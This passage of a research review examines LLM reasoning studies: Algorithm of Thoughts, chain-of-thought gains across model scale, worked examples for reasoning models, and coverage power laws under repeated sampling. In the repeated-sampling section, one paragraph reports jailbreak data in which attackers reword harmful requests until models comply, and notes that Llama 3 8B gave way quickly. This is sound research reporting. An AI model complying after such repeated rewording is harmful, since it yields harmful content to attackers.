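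The examples may need less expertise than this suggests. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) introduced a revised method called AoT+ and tested whether the search shown in each example has to be intelligent. They built each search by jumping at random between steps from one successful and four failed attempts at a problem, always ending with the last steps of the successful one. On the Game of 24, these random searches led to a 70% success rate, against 71% with searches based on human intuition. Results were also about equal on crosswords (54% against 52%) and creative writing. The prompt writer still needs a correct solution for each example, but apparently not a clever way of finding it.

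The best-of-three scores also need caution. Xia and colleagues generated three outputs and recorded the highest accuracy. If they kept the best output for each instance, they had to know the right answer to choose it. The score is then coverage, the share of instances with at least one correct output, and a user without the answers would do worse. If they kept the best of three complete runs, the score is from the luckiest run. Even with this advantage, the gains were small and about what repetition alone would produce. Three independent attempts that each succeed 3% of the time have a coverage of $1 - 0.97^3$, or 8.7%, and Claude scored 9% with AoT on Trip Planning.

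### The complexity theorems

Xia and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for why in-context search and thinking work well together. It concerns expressivity, meaning which problems a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) could solve with suitable weights and enough room to write. The theorems use four standard classes of yes-or-no problems:

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$.
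- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- EXP and NEXP are the counterparts of P and NP with exponential time in place of polynomial time.

| Prompt | What must stay within the length limit | Polynomial length | Exponential length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | All the reasoning steps | P | EXP |
| AoT | The steps along one successful path | NP | NEXP |

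The result for CoT with polynomial length comes from earlier work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. They showed that a transformer can imitate a computer by writing one token for each step of the computation and looking back through its own text for the last value stored in each memory location. They also showed that an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens on an input of length $n$ in roughly $n^2 + t^2$ steps. Transformers with polynomial-length CoT can therefore solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

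For AoT, Xia and colleagues add guessing, in which the transformer writes down a candidate solution, checks it step by step, and backtracks to try another if the check fails. They represent thinking mode through the length limit, assuming that a model writes a polynomial number of tokens with thinking off and can write exponentially many with thinking on.

The difference between the CoT and AoT rows depends on the phrase "along any single accepting computational path" in the theorems. An accepting path is the branch of the search that ends in a solution. For the six-city trip, the path is Edinburgh, Milan, Copenhagen and so on, and the dead ends that begin in Riga don't count. Under the formal definition, a search with a successful path of length $a(n)$ may use on the order of $b^{a(n)}$ tokens, for some $b$ greater than 1. In a remark on the definition, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that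 an exhaustive search may take exponentially many tokens for a path of polynomial length, and doubly exponentially many for a path of exponential length.

An actual model has to write out its dead ends too. If the limit applied to everything the model writes, the CoT theorem would also cover AoT, and a transformer restricted to a polynomial number of tokens could decide only problems in P, whatever its prompt. AoT gets the larger class because its failed attempts don't count toward the limit. This way of counting goes back to the original AoT paper, in which Sel and colleagues argued informally that AoT extends transformers from P to NP if a transformer can generate $a^n$ intermediate tokens.

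The proof for AoT also seems to have a gap. Xia and colleagues argue that AoT with a polynomial path stays within NP because a computer can check the path token by token, assuming the preceding text fully determines each token. But such a model has only one possible path, which the computer could generate itself in polynomial time, and that would put the problem in P. The other half of the proof needs a model that explores many candidates, so the two halves appear to assume different kinds of model.

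Even if correct, theorems of this type could not explain why Claude gained 29 points on Vertex Cover and Qwen3 gained 2. They establish that for each problem in a class, some transformer can solve it. The proofs construct that transformer's weights, which training is not guaranteed to find. The assumptions, such as a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, describe an idealised design and so put Claude and Qwen3 in the same class. Complexity classes also describe how effort grows as problems get larger without limit, but the experiment used a single difficulty level.

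Reliability is a more plausible explanation for the difference. Suppose that a search takes $m$ updates to the state of the problem, that a model gets each one right with probability $r$, and that any error makes the answer wrong. The chance of success is then $r^m$. Over 100 updates, a model with $r = 0.99$ succeeds 37% of the time, and one with $r = 0.96$ only 2% of the time. In their work on AoT+, Sel and colleagues found that models using AoT often lost track of the current state, at all stages of the search. AoT+ therefore has the model restate the full state at regular intervals, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the state from a long history of moves.

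A single value of $r$ for each model still doesn't fit the results. If it did, the ratio of the logarithm of Claude's success rate to that of Qwen3's would be the same on every task, because $m$ cancels out. With AoT and thinking, this ratio is 0.30 on Vertex Cover and 0.76 on Trip Planning, and the gap is about three times its standard error. If this simple account is roughly right, Qwen3's reliability relative to Claude's must depend on the kind of problem.

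### Earlier tests with other models

The original AoT paper has some evidence on how models differ. Sel and colleagues developed AoT to get the benefits of tree search without many separate queries. On 100 instances of the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 7.3% with direct prompting and 4.0% with CoT. Tree of Thoughts reached 69% with about 109 queries per game, and AoT reached 71% with one. AoT failed another 7% of the games only because the model found a solution but then wrote it up incorrectly or kept searching.

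They also ran AoT on two models from other developers. Anthropic's Claude 3 rose from 6% to 68%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 6% to 55%. The benefit therefore appeared in three model families, but models with nearly identical direct scores differed by up to 16 points with AoT. As with the zero scores in Xia and colleagues' study, the direct scores did not help predict which model would gain more.

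GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, solved only 3% of the games with AoT, the same as with CoT. This fits the suggestion in the paper's limitations section that less capable models might gain less. But Sel and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 900 examples. It solved 12% of the games after training on CoT examples and 63% after training on AoT examples, close to GPT-4's score from prompting alone. The older model evidently could carry out the search but could not learn it from a few examples in a prompt. A model may therefore gain little from a search prompt because it lacks practice with the procedure, which a fairly small amount of training can provide.

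AoT also adds little where CoT already works well. GPT-4's score rose from 86% with CoT to 89% with AoT on grade-school mathematics, and from 82% to 84% on a test of everyday reasoning.

### The 8-puzzle test

In a November 2025 paper, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling tested four newer models on the 8-puzzle, a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. They generated 50 random puzzles, ten in each of five difficulty bands, and gave the models no access to code or other tools. One prompt stated only the rules, and the CoT and AoT prompts each added the same three solved puzzles.

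OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22% with CoT and 30% with AoT. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also solved 8% with the rules alone, but fewer with CoT or AoT. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the rules alone and none with CoT or AoT. Llama 3.1 8B solved none under any prompt. Schepanowski and Ling concluded that the value of advanced prompting depends on the model, and that such prompting worsened the performance of GPT-5-mini and Gemini.

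GPT-5-Thinking's improvement from 4 solved puzzles to 15 is reasonably secure, with a p of about 0.01. The evidence of harm is much weaker. Gemini solved one fewer puzzle. GPT-5-mini went from four solved puzzles to between one and three, and even a fall from four to one would have a p of 0.36. GPT-5-mini also declined to give a solution or asked for clarification much more often, which is better evidence that the longer prompts caused trouble. The data support the conclusion that GPT-5-mini failed to gain from AoT while GPT-5-Thinking gained about 22 points.

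That comparison is more informative than the one between Claude and Qwen3 because the two GPT-5 models share a developer and started from about the same score. Neither the baseline nor the most obvious family differences can therefore explain the gap. The result is consistent with the gain rising with general capability, measured by something other than the baseline task score. However, this is only one pair of models on one puzzle, and they may also differ in the length of their reasoning.

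The AoT prompt in this study also demonstrated a weaker search than Xia and colleagues' prompt. It told the model to prefer moves that reduce the total distance of the tiles from their goal positions, but harder 8-puzzles, which can need up to 31 moves, often require moves that temporarily increase this distance. All three example puzzles take six moves or fewer, and none of the solutions backtracks. One example also lists an illegal option, sliding tile 6 when only tiles 5, 7 and 8 can move. Illegal moves were the main reason Gemini failed, so an error-free prompt with real dead ends might have produced different results.

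Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position. In the most helpful version, they also told the model what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate with AoT rose from 30% to 68%, using an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle. GPT-5-mini and Gemini never exceeded 18% under any combination of prompt and feedback, and Llama stayed at zero.

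In a final experiment, a program kept track of the board and listed the legal moves, and the model only had to choose one move at a time. No model solved any puzzle this way, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. The program gave the model only its previous move, with no record of the other positions it had visited, so the model could no longer search within one continuous text. Having the program check the moves apparently did not make up for this.

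## Prompting: how gains change as models improve

The studies of Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT) each compared only a few models. Researchers have tested chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting on many more, from early models with a few hundred million parameters to current reasoning models, so the CoT results show more clearly how the gain from a prompt changes as models improve. On mathematics, the gain grew with capability at first, then shrank and sometimes turned negative in models trained to reason step by step.

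### Gains that appeared only in large models

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested several sizes of GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, the largest with 540 billion parameters. CoT examples helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and the gains were larger on harder problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, CoT more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On single-step problems, it made little difference or lowered the score.

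*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) classed CoT prompting as an emergent ability, meaning it has no effect or does harm until a model is large enough. The paper put the point where CoT starts to help at about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations of training.

Size may have mattered because larger models skip fewer steps and misunderstand less often. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which the largest version of LaMDA reached a wrong answer. In 46%, the reasoning was almost correct, with one slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM avoided many of the missing steps and misunderstandings that the 62-billion-parameter version had produced.

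Steady improvement in single steps can look like a sudden jump in final answers. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey, mentions as an explanation that grading only the final answer misses progress in the steps before it. As in the earlier reliability calculation, the chances of getting each step right multiply, so on five-step problems, a rise from 80% to 95% per step lifts the share solved from 33% to 77%.

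The size threshold for gains from CoT was probably never sharp, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM already gained a good deal on grade-school math, as the earlier estimate of its compute multiplier showed. According to the survey, size is probably not the whole explanation either, because models trained on program code seemed to benefit more readily.

### From a threshold to a curve

With three to five sizes per family, nobody could tell a jump from a steep but smooth rise. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled many families instead. They used only pretrained models, and their method has five steps:

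1. Collect the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and multilingual skill.
2. Reduce the scores to three principal components, which together capture about 97% of the variation. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captures nearly 80% alone.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts GSM8K scores from the components when the prompt has solved examples without working. Fit another for prompts with eight CoT examples.
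4. Convert capability into a common unit, the training compute that a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well.
5. Take the gap between the two curves as the gain from CoT.

They left GSM8K itself out of the capability index for this analysis, so luck in a model's baseline score could not affect both axes.

Ruan and colleagues published the fitted formulas. If $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the Llama-2-equivalent compute, in units of $10^{21}$ operations, the score $s$ without CoT and the score $s'$ with it are

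$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.09x - 4.77, \qquad \ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = 2.04x - 5.53.$$

The first three rows below use the training compute of the Llama-2 models. The last two extend the curves to more capable models.

| Capability equivalent to | Without CoT | With CoT | Points | Ratio | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.5% | 16.7% | 10 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 8.5% | 25.8% | 17 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
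| Llama-2 70B | 17.0% | 60.7% | 44 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 times the compute of 70B | 30.6% | 86.5% | 56 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 50 times the compute of 70B | 56.7% | 98.0% | 41 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

Up to the level of Llama-2 70B, the gain rises on every measure. Beyond that, the point gain peaks at about 56 and falls, because the score with CoT approaches 100% while the score without it still has room to rise. The log-odds gain keeps rising because the two formulas are straight lines with different slopes. The curves cross at about $6\times10^{21}$ operations, where both scores are only 2%. So when a small model doesn't benefit from CoT on this benchmark, it may be at the low end of a smooth curve.

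To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the scores of the 30 trained with more. The predictions were fairly accurate both with and without CoT, and more accurate than predictions based on model size or training compute. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. These forecasts were reasonably accurate, although those for prompting without CoT were somewhat off. The predicted gain from CoT is the difference between the predictions with and without it, so errors in either one affect it.

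Some techniques depend on capability more than others. Ruan and colleagues also tested self-consistency, in which a model writes several chains of thought (here five) and submits the most common answer. Their formulas imply that CoT adds 10 points at the level of Llama-2 7B and 44 at the level of 70B, and that voting adds about 1 and 5 points more, respectively. How quickly the gain from CoT grows also depends on the task. A tenfold increase in equivalent compute raises the log-odds gain by 0.36 on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks, and by 0.95 on GSM8K.

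From the fitted weights, Ruan and colleagues concluded that general knowledge, measured by MMLU, and programming, measured by HumanEval, matter most for gains from CoT. On GSM8K, adding CoT raised the weight on MMLU from 1.53 to 5.03 and the weight on HumanEval from 1.92 to 2.58. On BIG-Bench Hard, the HumanEval weight rose from 3.63 to 5.62, but the MMLU weight fell from 1.41 to 0.84. Programming is thus more consistently associated with gains, which fits the survey's observation about code. However, benchmark scores are correlated, so the individual weights are not very reliable.

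This is good evidence that the rising pattern holds across families of pretrained models, but it isn't a direct test, because Ruan and colleagues fitted one pair of curves to all the families. They assumed that $a_f$ and $b_f$ in the earlier cross-family equation are the same for every family, and that families differ only in how much capability they get from their training compute. They found that most families benefit from CoT similarly. Microsoft's Phi, trained on synthetic textbook-style data, and the programming model DeepSeek-Coder start to benefit at lower training compute, but their gains then grow more slowly. Fitting separate curves for each family would show whether equally capable models from different families gain equally.

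### When models reason without being asked

None of those 77 models had instruction tuning or reasoning training. In the baseline, they also answered without any working, whereas later models usually write out their working even when the prompt contains only the problem.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang et al., 2026) measured what CoT prompts add for such models. It tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Mathstral was specially trained in multi-step mathematics, Qwen2.5 was a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama 3.1 was a general model with no such emphasis. The last column gives each model's best result out of twenty, one for each combination of five numbers of examples, two versions of the prompt and two ways of reading the answer.

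| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

The short instruction added 14.1 points for Llama and 2.3 each for Mathstral and Qwen. Llama's gain was also larger in log odds (0.75, compared with 0.18 for Mathstral and 0.25 for Qwen), so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the difference. With about 1,300 test problems, each score has a standard error of around one point, so the two smaller gains could be close to zero.

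Worked examples helped Llama about as much as the instruction did, but lowered Mathstral's score by nearly 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with worked examples, five points below its score with the problem alone. But their results table includes a score of 87.6%, which would make the loss only one point. The strong evidence of harm therefore comes only from Mathstral.

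In one of their sample problems, the task was to find how much water remains after someone mixes two fruit drinks and spills a litre of one. Given only the problem, Llama began with the wrong answer, 16 litres. Its working then reached the correct answer, 15, but it kept going and returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the steps first and answered 15. The instruction to think step by step makes a model like Llama reason before it answers, which Mathstral already does without being told.

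An instruction is redundant if the behaviour is already there, which explains a gain near zero but not a loss. Pushkin and colleagues argue that the examples cause the loss by distracting the model, which has to imitate someone else's style and layout while it solves the problem. They tested this by replacing the dataset's examples with solutions each model wrote itself. Mathstral's score rose to between 81.6% and 83.6%, almost matching its score without examples. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the style of the examples rather than their presence.

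Training explains these results better than general capability does. Qwen had the highest score, but Mathstral, which had the most specialised training, lost the most. Three models of similar size from three developers cannot establish a trend "as LLMs improve", in the words of the paper's title, but they show that a prompt can lose its value without the model becoming larger.

For models with built-in reasoning, the instruction to think step by step may add nothing. An evaluation by Meincke and colleagues in 2025 had already found only minimal benefit, according to Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*. Salah and Muneer gave xAI's Grok-4.1 39 olympiad-level problems, with and without the instruction, at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). With extended reasoning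 on, Grok solved the following numbers of problems:

| Temperature | Problem only | With "Solve this step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that the best prompt depends on the temperature. But the largest difference is three problems, and each setting had only one response per problem. The rows add up to 87 correct answers out of 156 without the instruction and 85 with it. These totals are compatible with no effect or with an effect of up to about ten percentage points in either direction.

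Step-by-step reasoning still helped in the same experiment. Averaged over both prompts and all temperatures, Grok solved 7% of the problems with extended reasoning off and 55% with it on. Training now produces the reasoning that a CoT prompt used to elicit, so the gain from adding the prompt no longer measures how much a model benefits from reasoning.

### Worked examples for reasoning models

*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek evaluates its R1 model without worked examples and that OpenAI recommends avoiding CoT prompts for its reasoning models. One possible reason is that the usual examples date from when models were weaker and are worse than the reasoning the new models produce themselves.

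Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with better examples. For each test question, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning on them into the prompt. All five open reasoning models they tested did worse than with no examples, both on the 2025 AIME (a mathematics contest) and on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). On AIME, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. Even models trained on R1's reasoning did worse, so neither poor examples nor an unfamiliar style can be the whole explanation.

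They propose two mechanisms. In the first, a model mistakes the new problem for the similar one in the prompt and copies its steps. Their example is unconvincing. The task is to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the supposed error is concluding that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. If each digit appears once, that conclusion is correct, because the digits total 36 and divisibility by 11 then forces the two sums to be equal.

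In the second mechanism, the model fails to adapt a useful strategy to a new problem. One prompt included an example in which no two neighbours could both be chosen, and the example's solution listed every forbidden pair. In the new problem, people chose chairs so that nobody had a neighbour on both sides, so the solution should list forbidden groups of three. The model skipped the listing and applied the rule about pairs.

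Wang and colleagues then developed a method called Insight-to-Solve, which uses the examples without letting the model copy them. The model compares the example problem with the new one, extracts the techniques that should carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the example's reasoning. On AIME, this raised GPT-4.1's score by 14.0 points, from 34.0% to 48.0%, and o1-mini's by 2.7 points. GPT-4.1 has no built-in thinking mode and o1-mini is a reasoning model, so the difference fits the view that a prompt adds less when training already supplies the reasoning. The contest has only 30 problems, which each model attempted five times, so o1-mini's gain amounts to four more correct answers in 150.

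Part of the improvement probably comes from extra computation, since Insight-to-Solve calls the model several times. For three smaller models, Wang and colleagues compared Insight-to-Solve with a majority vote over three answers. Both methods make the same number of calls that include the question.

| Model | AIME, one answer | Vote over three answers | Insight-to-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% |
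| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The method gained 4 to 6 points over a single answer but only 1 to 3 over the vote. On GPQA, its advantage over the vote was at most 0.2 points. The 14-point gain for GPT-4.1 is relative to a single answer, so some of it might also disappear in a comparison with a vote. The results show that worked examples need not harm a reasoning model, but not that they help it much.

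### Failing to reason and failing to format

Some of the change in a score comes from the format of the answer rather than from the reasoning. Pushkin and colleagues separated the two effects by grading the same outputs in two ways. In the first, a program searched for the answer in the dataset's own format, four hash signs followed by a number. In the second, the model restated its final answer as a single number.

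| Model | Worked examples | Score by fixed layout | No valid answer found | Score after restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 10.6% | 87.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 78.8% | 1.0% | 79.3% |
| Mathstral-7B | 1 | 60.8% | 17.3% | 72.2% |
| Mathstral-7B | 16 | 72.2% | 0.7% | 72.3% |

Raising the number of examples from 1 to 16 made Qwen's answers slightly less accurate. Its score still rose by 78 points when graded by layout alone, because the extra examples mostly taught it where to put the hash signs. Mathstral's loss from worked examples came from getting more problems wrong, since its score stayed at 72 to 74% even when almost every answer was readable.

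Salah and Muneer had a similar problem with Grok. Their automatic grader put overall accuracy at 22 to 24%, but checking the answers by hand raised it to 29 to 32%. This correction was about as large as the biggest difference they found between prompts.

Format also partly explains the more varied results on spatial reasoning. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six levels of questions about household scenes described in words, using both a direct prompt and a reasoning prompt. One level involves viewpoint, such as converting between a compass direction and what lies to a person's left. At the highest level, the model must write the scene as a graph of objects and relations in JSON, a strict machine-readable format. The table shows how many percentage points the score changed when a reasoning prompt replaced the direct one.

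| Model | Viewpoint questions | Scene graph in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +32.4 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | +23.8 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.2 | −7.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | +8.9 | −13.8 |
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −5.6 | −21.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −14.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15.6 | +1.1 |

Qwen3.5-Flash gained 24 points on one level and lost 20 on the other. Reasoning in words helps a model work out a viewpoint, but it can make it harder to produce strict JSON. With the reasoning prompt, 11 of the 13 models produced valid JSON less often, and Mistral-7B's share fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Pan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning and the JSON competed for a limited number of tokens. If so, a higher token limit or a separate final step for the JSON should recover much of the loss.

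Guessing may have distorted the viewpoint scores as well. The viewpoint score is an average over five subtasks, one of which is a yes-or-no question. With the direct prompt, Qwen2.5-7B got 90% on this subtask in English but between 0 and 3% in most other languages. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a pattern specific to English rather than real skill. The English result adds 18 points to the model's average, so its 15.6-point loss could largely come from losing correct guesses on this subtask. GPT-4o got 77% on the same subtask, so its much smaller loss could have the same cause. Gemini got only 4%, so guessing on that subtask cannot explain its 14.8-point loss.

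These gains have no simple relationship to capability. Of the four models the study groups as leading closed models, two improved a lot on viewpoint and two got worse. Pan and colleagues left models with native long reasoning to future work, so their study doesn't show whether training models to reason at length removes the benefit here, as it seems to in mathematics.

### Which prompts still help stronger models

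The gain from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting on mathematics seems to rise and then fall as models improve. It rises among pretrained models because the better ones can carry out the steps. It falls once training leads models to write those steps unprompted, because their baseline scores then already include most of the gain. For these models, a bare instruction to think step by step adds little, and worked examples in an unfamiliar style can hurt performance. The evidence for the rise covers many model families, while the evidence for the fall comes from fewer models and small test sets. The fall may also depend more on how a model was trained than on how capable it is.

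Whether a worked example helps a reasoning model probably depends on how closely it matches the new problem, which would explain two results that seem to conflict. In the AoT results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on solved 4 trip-planning problems with a direct prompt and 40 with a prompt that demonstrated a search. On contest mathematics, examples of R1's detailed reasoning made other reasoning models worse. Every trip-planning problem has the same rules and can be solved by the same search, so the model can follow the demonstrated procedure almost unchanged. Two contest problems may share their wording but need different ideas, in which case a model that follows the example closely will go wrong.

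On this account, a prompt still helps a strong model if it supplies a procedure or rule that applies to the new problem and that the model would not have used unprompted. Stronger models can gain more from such a prompt because they are more likely to carry out a long procedure without mistakes. One could test this by giving several sizes of one reasoning model the same demonstration of a search procedure, both on problems that the procedure solves and on similar-looking problems that it does not. If the account is right, larger models should gain more on the problems that the procedure solves, and every size should gain little or lose accuracy on the others.

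## Repeated sampling: when more attempts help weak and strong models

Repeated sampling runs the same model on the same prompt multiple times and relies on randomness in the output to make the attempts differ. Its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Accuracy can realistically reach coverage for formal proofs and some programming tasks, where a program can check each attempt, but rarely elsewhere.

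### Equal scores, different gains

The earlier formula for repeated attempts applies to a single problem, so for a whole benchmark it has to be averaged. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its expected coverage on $n$ problems after $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k.$$

Consider two invented models that both score 20% with one attempt. The even model has a 20% chance on every problem. The all-or-nothing model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Real models lie somewhere in between, so the table adds an uneven model with the same average. Its success rate is below 1% on about a third of the problems and below 1 in 10,000 on a tenth of them. (In general, the share of problems with a rate below $p$ is $p^{1/4}$.)

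| Attempts | Even model | Uneven model | All-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 71% | 20% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 20% |

Ten attempts add 69 points for the even model, 30 for the uneven one and nothing for the all-or-nothing one. A capability index built from average scores could not predict these differences, because the gain depends on how many problems have success rates near zero and how close to zero those rates are. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will probably solve it within 100 attempts, but the chance is only 1% if it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries.

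An evaluator can get a first idea of the difference by running each problem only twice. The second attempt raises coverage by 16 points for the even model, 9 for the uneven one and 0 for the all-or-nothing one.

### Why coverage often follows a power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that coverage often grew in a regular way. It roughly followed

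$$-\ln \text{coverage}(k) \approx a\,k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and benchmark. Once coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Ten times as many attempts then divide that share by a fixed factor, $10^b$.

This is odd because the chance of repeated failure on any single problem falls much faster than a power law. With a 20% success rate, ten attempts all fail 11% of the time and twenty all fail 1% of the time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the slower overall decline to the spread of success rates across problems. Easier problems tend to be solved first, which leaves harder ones for later attempts. The problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts are mostly those with a success rate below about $1/k$. For the uneven model, 10% of problems have a success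 rate below 1 in 10,000, and 9% remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts.

They proved that coverage follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of success rates near zero is approximately $C p^{b-1}$ for some constant $C$. Under mild conditions, a true power law also implies a density of this shape. The uneven model has $b = 1/4$. Success rates spread evenly from zero upwards give $b = 1$, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. If even the hardest problem has a success rate well above zero, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially rather than as a power law.

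Schaeffer and colleagues found the expected heavy tail of near-zero success rates in Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia, a family of small pretrained models, on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They also examined data on jailbreaking, where an attacker repeatedly rewords a harmful request until a model complies. The same arithmetic applies, with the attacker's attempts in place of the model's. Most models also followed a power law in this data, but Llama 3 8B was jailbroken faster than any power law would predict. Every prompt worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of prompts that almost never worked.

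It is less clear why benchmarks have such tails. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include problems with a range of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to publish striking patterns. If the first conjecture is right, the exponent depends on the benchmark as well as the model, so a new set of problems could change it even if the model stayed the same.

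The tail is also hard to measure. If a model fails a problem 10,000 times, its success rate could be 1 in 20,000 or effectively zero. The fitted power law assumes that coverage eventually reaches 100%, so it will be too optimistic if the model can never solve some problems. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success rates and calculate the coverage curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error by about a factor of ten.

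### Coverage by family and size

Brown and colleagues ran the largest early test across model families, with models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Their Pythia results show how coverage changes with model size within one family. The next table lists coverage calculated from the constants that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to those results.

| Pythia model | Exponent $b$ | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
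|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.194 | 0.03% | 4% | 26% |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 0.14% | 16% | 61% |
| 410 million | 0.286 | 0.40% | 23% | 67% |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 0.43% | 28% | 74% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 1.7% | 42% | 83% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 | 1.4% | 42% | 84% |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

The fits are only approximate. For the 160-million-parameter model, measured coverage was 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. But the gain in percentage points clearly rises with model size at both 100 and 10,000 attempts. The ratio of coverage with 10,000 attempts to coverage with one falls from about 800 for the smallest model to about 50 for the largest. The log-odds gain from 10,000 attempts shows little trend, ranging from 5.7 to 7.0. Brown and colleagues' remark that smaller models show "some of the sharpest increases in coverage" is true of the ratio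 but not of the number of extra problems solved in this family.

The same Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, a more than 300-fold increase but a gain of only seven percentage points. Pythia-160M gained far more than that on mathematics but nothing on programming, so whether a weak model benefits from many attempts seems to depend on whether it already has some ability at the particular task.

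Brown and colleagues noticed that models in the same family had coverage curves of nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. A larger model's curve looked like a smaller model's shifted to the left, as if each of its attempts were worth a fixed number of the smaller model's. If this pattern were exact, the gain in percentage points from, say, ten attempts would rise and then fall as models improved, because the curve is S-shaped and steepest in the middle.

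The shift is probably not exact, at least for Pythia. Two power-law curves that differ only by a shift must have the same exponent, but the fitted exponent nearly doubles between the smallest and largest models. According to the fits, the 70-million-parameter model needs about 31 attempts to match one attempt by the 12-billion-parameter model. To match 100 attempts, it would need about 200,000, though this figure extrapolates well beyond the data. The larger model has a higher average success rate and a smaller share of problems that it almost never solves, so extra attempts initially widen its lead.

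Some of the coverage of very weak models may also be luck. On MATH, Brown and colleagues counted an attempt as correct if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the answer on each attempt has a 63% chance of guessing it at least once in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers and found over 90% of them sound, but these came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school problems. A model as weak as Pythia-160M could well be guessing more often.

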